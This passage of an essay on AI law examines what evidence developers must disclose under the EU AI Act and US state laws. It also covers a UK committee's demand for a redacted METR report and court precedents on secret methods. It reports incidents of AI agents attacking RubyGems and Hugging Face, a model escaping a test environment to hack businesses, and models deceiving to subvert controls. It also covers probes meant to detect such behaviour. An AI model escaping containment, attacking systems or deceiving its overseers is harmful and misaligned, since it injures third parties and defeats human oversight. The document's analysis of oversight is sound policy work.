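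In the European Union, the regulator has the broadest powers. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also give technical documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. A developer that follows the Code sends the AI Office a report on each model. It publishes a summary, without commercially sensitive details, only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

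If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. The Act as adopted made these duties enforceable from August 2026. Officials must protect trade secrets, so an evaluation could satisfy the Commission while the public learns little beyond the outcome.

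| Law | What the public gets | What the government gets | Who else can examine the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework and summaries of risk assessments, with redactions | Confidential summaries about internal use | Nobody by express right |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same kinds of document as in California | Reports to a new state office | No required auditor |
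| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The same, plus a redacted audit report | The redacted audit report and summaries about internal use | An auditor chosen by the developer |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A summary where necessary | Full reports, and access to the model on request | Experts appointed by the Commission |

The operative sections of the California and Illinois laws do not mention activations, probes or interpretability. They mention model weights only as something to protect from theft or tampering. Illinois requires the summaries in machine-readable form, "to facilitate verification of model claims". That format would make it easier to compare figures across models, but it would not make a figure such as a false-alarm rate easier to verify.

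Article 92 doesn't mention activations, but the EU's powers could plausibly extend to them, and "state-of-the-art" evaluation might one day include interpretability. The Act comes closest to addressing interpretability in Article 14, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Seth and Sankarapu object that the Act sets no standard for how faithful an interpretation has to be. A picture of which words a model attended to would technically meet this requirement, even if it revealed little about why the model gave its answer.

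### Complying with a law and proving a claim

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that its probes found no sign that a model would try to evade control. It redacts the details of the probes as trade secrets, explains why, and keeps the full text for five years. The developer has met California's disclosure requirements, even if its probes would miss most models that would try to evade control. The law also sets deadlines, so a developer with excellent evidence could break it by publishing a week late.

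SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The ban therefore deters dishonest claims more than unsound ones, since an honest mistake with an immature tool would usually be exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which the law's heavier duties apply, so a company would probably worry more about the embarrassment of a public lawsuit.

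A confidential filing may be useful to the government without giving anyone else a reason to believe it. An emergency agency might sensibly accept a three-page summary to learn where trouble could arise, without certifying the model. But a citizen who hears only that the company filed an assessment learns almost nothing about whether the assessment is right. A company would mislead the public if it implied that the state had endorsed its interpretation of a model by receiving the filing.

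The Illinois audit could give the public more, depending on how auditors interpret their job. They must judge whether the developer "substantially complied" with a section of the Act that includes the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore reasonably ask for the evidence behind a claim that rests on interpretability, including the runs that the developer left out. The published report must describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. Readers should look there first to see whether the auditor examined the probe's scores on every prompt or only confirmed that the company has a policy on probes.

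### A survey of 21 governance documents

Seth and Sankarapu tried to measure how far rules of this kind go beyond what anyone can verify. They surveyed 21 laws, voluntary codes and similar documents, most of them from 2019 to early 2026. For each document, they compared the level of access required for the evidence it accepts with the highest level that independent evaluators such as METR and UK AISI routinely get. The scale runs from black-box access to access that a state obtains through its legal powers.

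A row is green if V is at least as high as A. It is amber if V is lower but secure access arrangements could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that verifiers don't yet have at scale. Of the 21 rows, sixteen are amber and three are red: SB 53, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. Singapore's AI Verify, which mostly concerns properties testable from outputs, is partly green, and a United Nations resolution has no colour. Seth and Sankarapu report that if the five most debatable amber rows were recoded as green for claims that output tests can settle, 17 of the 21 rows would still fall short on some kind of claim.

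They acknowledge that their coding is partly normative, because V depends on what they think a verifier should be able to obtain in ordinary practice. They checked only four rows against the primary texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. SB 53 was one of the four, but they wrongly state that it has no civil penalties.

A more serious problem is that the colours don't follow from the definitions. Seth and Sankarapu record the EU's Code of Practice as needing only access to outputs, which evaluators already have, so it should be green, but they make it amber. Their explanation of the SB 53 row suggests why. They ask what it would take to verify that a model has no hidden objectives, and they treat this as something the law implicitly requires. SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk and summarise the result, but it doesn't require anyone to establish that a model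 has no hidden objectives.

So the survey is better evidence about the strongest safety claims than about what the laws require. It would be a mistake to quote it as showing that nearly every AI law requires the impossible. The more modest conclusion seems right, that evaluators' usual access is not enough to rule out a hidden objective, and it doesn't depend on the survey's colours. The survey omits the RAISE Act and predates Illinois's law.

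Seth and Sankarapu want laws to distinguish between evidence that stands in for a property and evidence that verifies it. They also suggest a voluntary pilot, with a target of 2028, in which a developer's filing under Article 55 could include a certificate from a 72-hour audit on sealed hardware. The certificate would give the probe's accuracy, the effect of disabling the components the probe points to, and a fingerprint of the software that ran.

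### A parliamentary committee asks for the redacted text

A legislature can also ask for evidence directly. On 27 November 2026, the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, sent Anthropic a letter about METR's heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reports that Byrne asked for the complete text or an explanation of each redaction and gave the company a week.

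Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the report or the omitted information, which she said was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She called the resulting difficulty of verification "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Her letter gave the same reason for all the redactions and did not discuss them individually.

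Byrne replied to White the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said this did not rule out showing it privately to a committee carrying out scrutiny. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is stronger. Fear of helping rivals is a reason not to publish, but a much weaker reason to refuse the committee a private copy, unless Anthropic doubts that the committee could keep it secret. METR had already read the material under similar conditions. The committee would also be more independent than METR, because it doesn't need Anthropic's cooperation to go on working. But METR's researchers found much of the redacted evidence hard to interpret, and a committee of MPs would find it harder. The MPs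 could probably tell whether the redactions hid something embarrassing, but with a set of activation readings they would need expert help to tell even that.

### Secret methods in court

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed factors for federal judges to consider before they admit expert testimony: whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often it produces errors, whether any standards govern its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. No single factor is decisive, and the Court said that publication is not essential. Some state courts use the older *Frye* test, which depends mainly on whether specialists generally accept the method.

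The answers to these questions would be mixed for natural language autoencoders. Anthropic has published the method and outsiders have tested it, but outsiders can't measure the error rate of the version built for a closed model. An expert who relied on that version to tell a jury that the model "knew" it was breaking the rules would have trouble defending the claim. A probe with a fixed threshold would be easier to defend, provided that someone had measured its false-alarm rate on the version of the model in dispute.

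In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case, prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. The defence wanted to examine the source code before a hearing on the program's reliability. The company that made it objected that the code was a trade secret and that its roughly 170,000 lines would take years to read. The trial judge sided with the company, but the appeals court ordered access under a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and what they may do with it.

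The judges weighed how specific the request was, whether expert testimony supported it, and whether a protective order could safeguard the company's property. They were not satisfied with studies showing that the program worked, many of which involved people connected with the company, and they noted that errors had been found in similar programs. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), however, a California appeals court refused a defendant access to the same program's code.

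*Pickett* weakens the argument that a method must be public to be challenged, because the defence's experts could look for faults in the code without handing it to the company's competitors. Unlike the reviewers in most confidential reviews of AI, these experts worked for the side challenging the evidence. Developers invite METR to review their work, and they will choose their own auditors in Illinois. A defendant's expert has every reason to find faults in the evidence and a hearing at which to present them.

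The comparison has limits. Pickett had a right to a fair trial and faced a long prison sentence. Readers of a system card have no comparable right to cross-examine the developer, and they usually have no case to bring unless something has already gone wrong. Source code is also much easier to inspect than a neural network. An expert can search code that people wrote for a faulty line, but nobody can find a fault by reading hundreds of billions of weights. An expert would need to run the model and the interpretability tool on their own examples.

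A laboratory can test a DNA analysis program by mixing DNA from known people and checking whether the program identifies them. There is no comparable test set for strategic deception, so both sides might still disagree about what a deception probe detects even with full access to it. The main benefit of access might then be learning how many probes the developer tried.

### Holding someone accountable for what an AI did

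Lawyers have begun to worry about cases where there is no reliable evidence of an AI's reasoning. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. They describe the summer of 2026 as the one when AI "turned guilty". Besides the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, they cite an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems in May, and a case where Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several businesses.

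Under California law, one kind of critical safety incident is a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it, but first has to recognise the deception. After Claude Mythos 5's attack in July, investigators still can't say for certain whether the model had fooled itself about its targets or was making an excuse. A reading of the model's activations may be the best evidence on such a question, and usually only the developer will have it.

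Accountability doesn't always require interpretability evidence. If a lorry's brakes fail, a court can hold the haulage company responsible. It could likewise find a developer negligent for giving internet access to an agent that it had no good way to monitor, without establishing what the agent intended. The lack of monitoring would then help the injured party's case. O'Keefe and Winter's argument is stronger where a rule depends on deception or on what somebody knew.

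Such rules may also discourage developers from examining their models' activations. A lawyer could cite Anthropic's June finding that Mythos 5 was aware of transgressing as proof that the company knew of the danger before July. A developer that had never looked would have no such finding in its system card. Legislators could remove this advantage by requiring developers to take certain readings and keep all the results, but neither California nor Illinois has done so.
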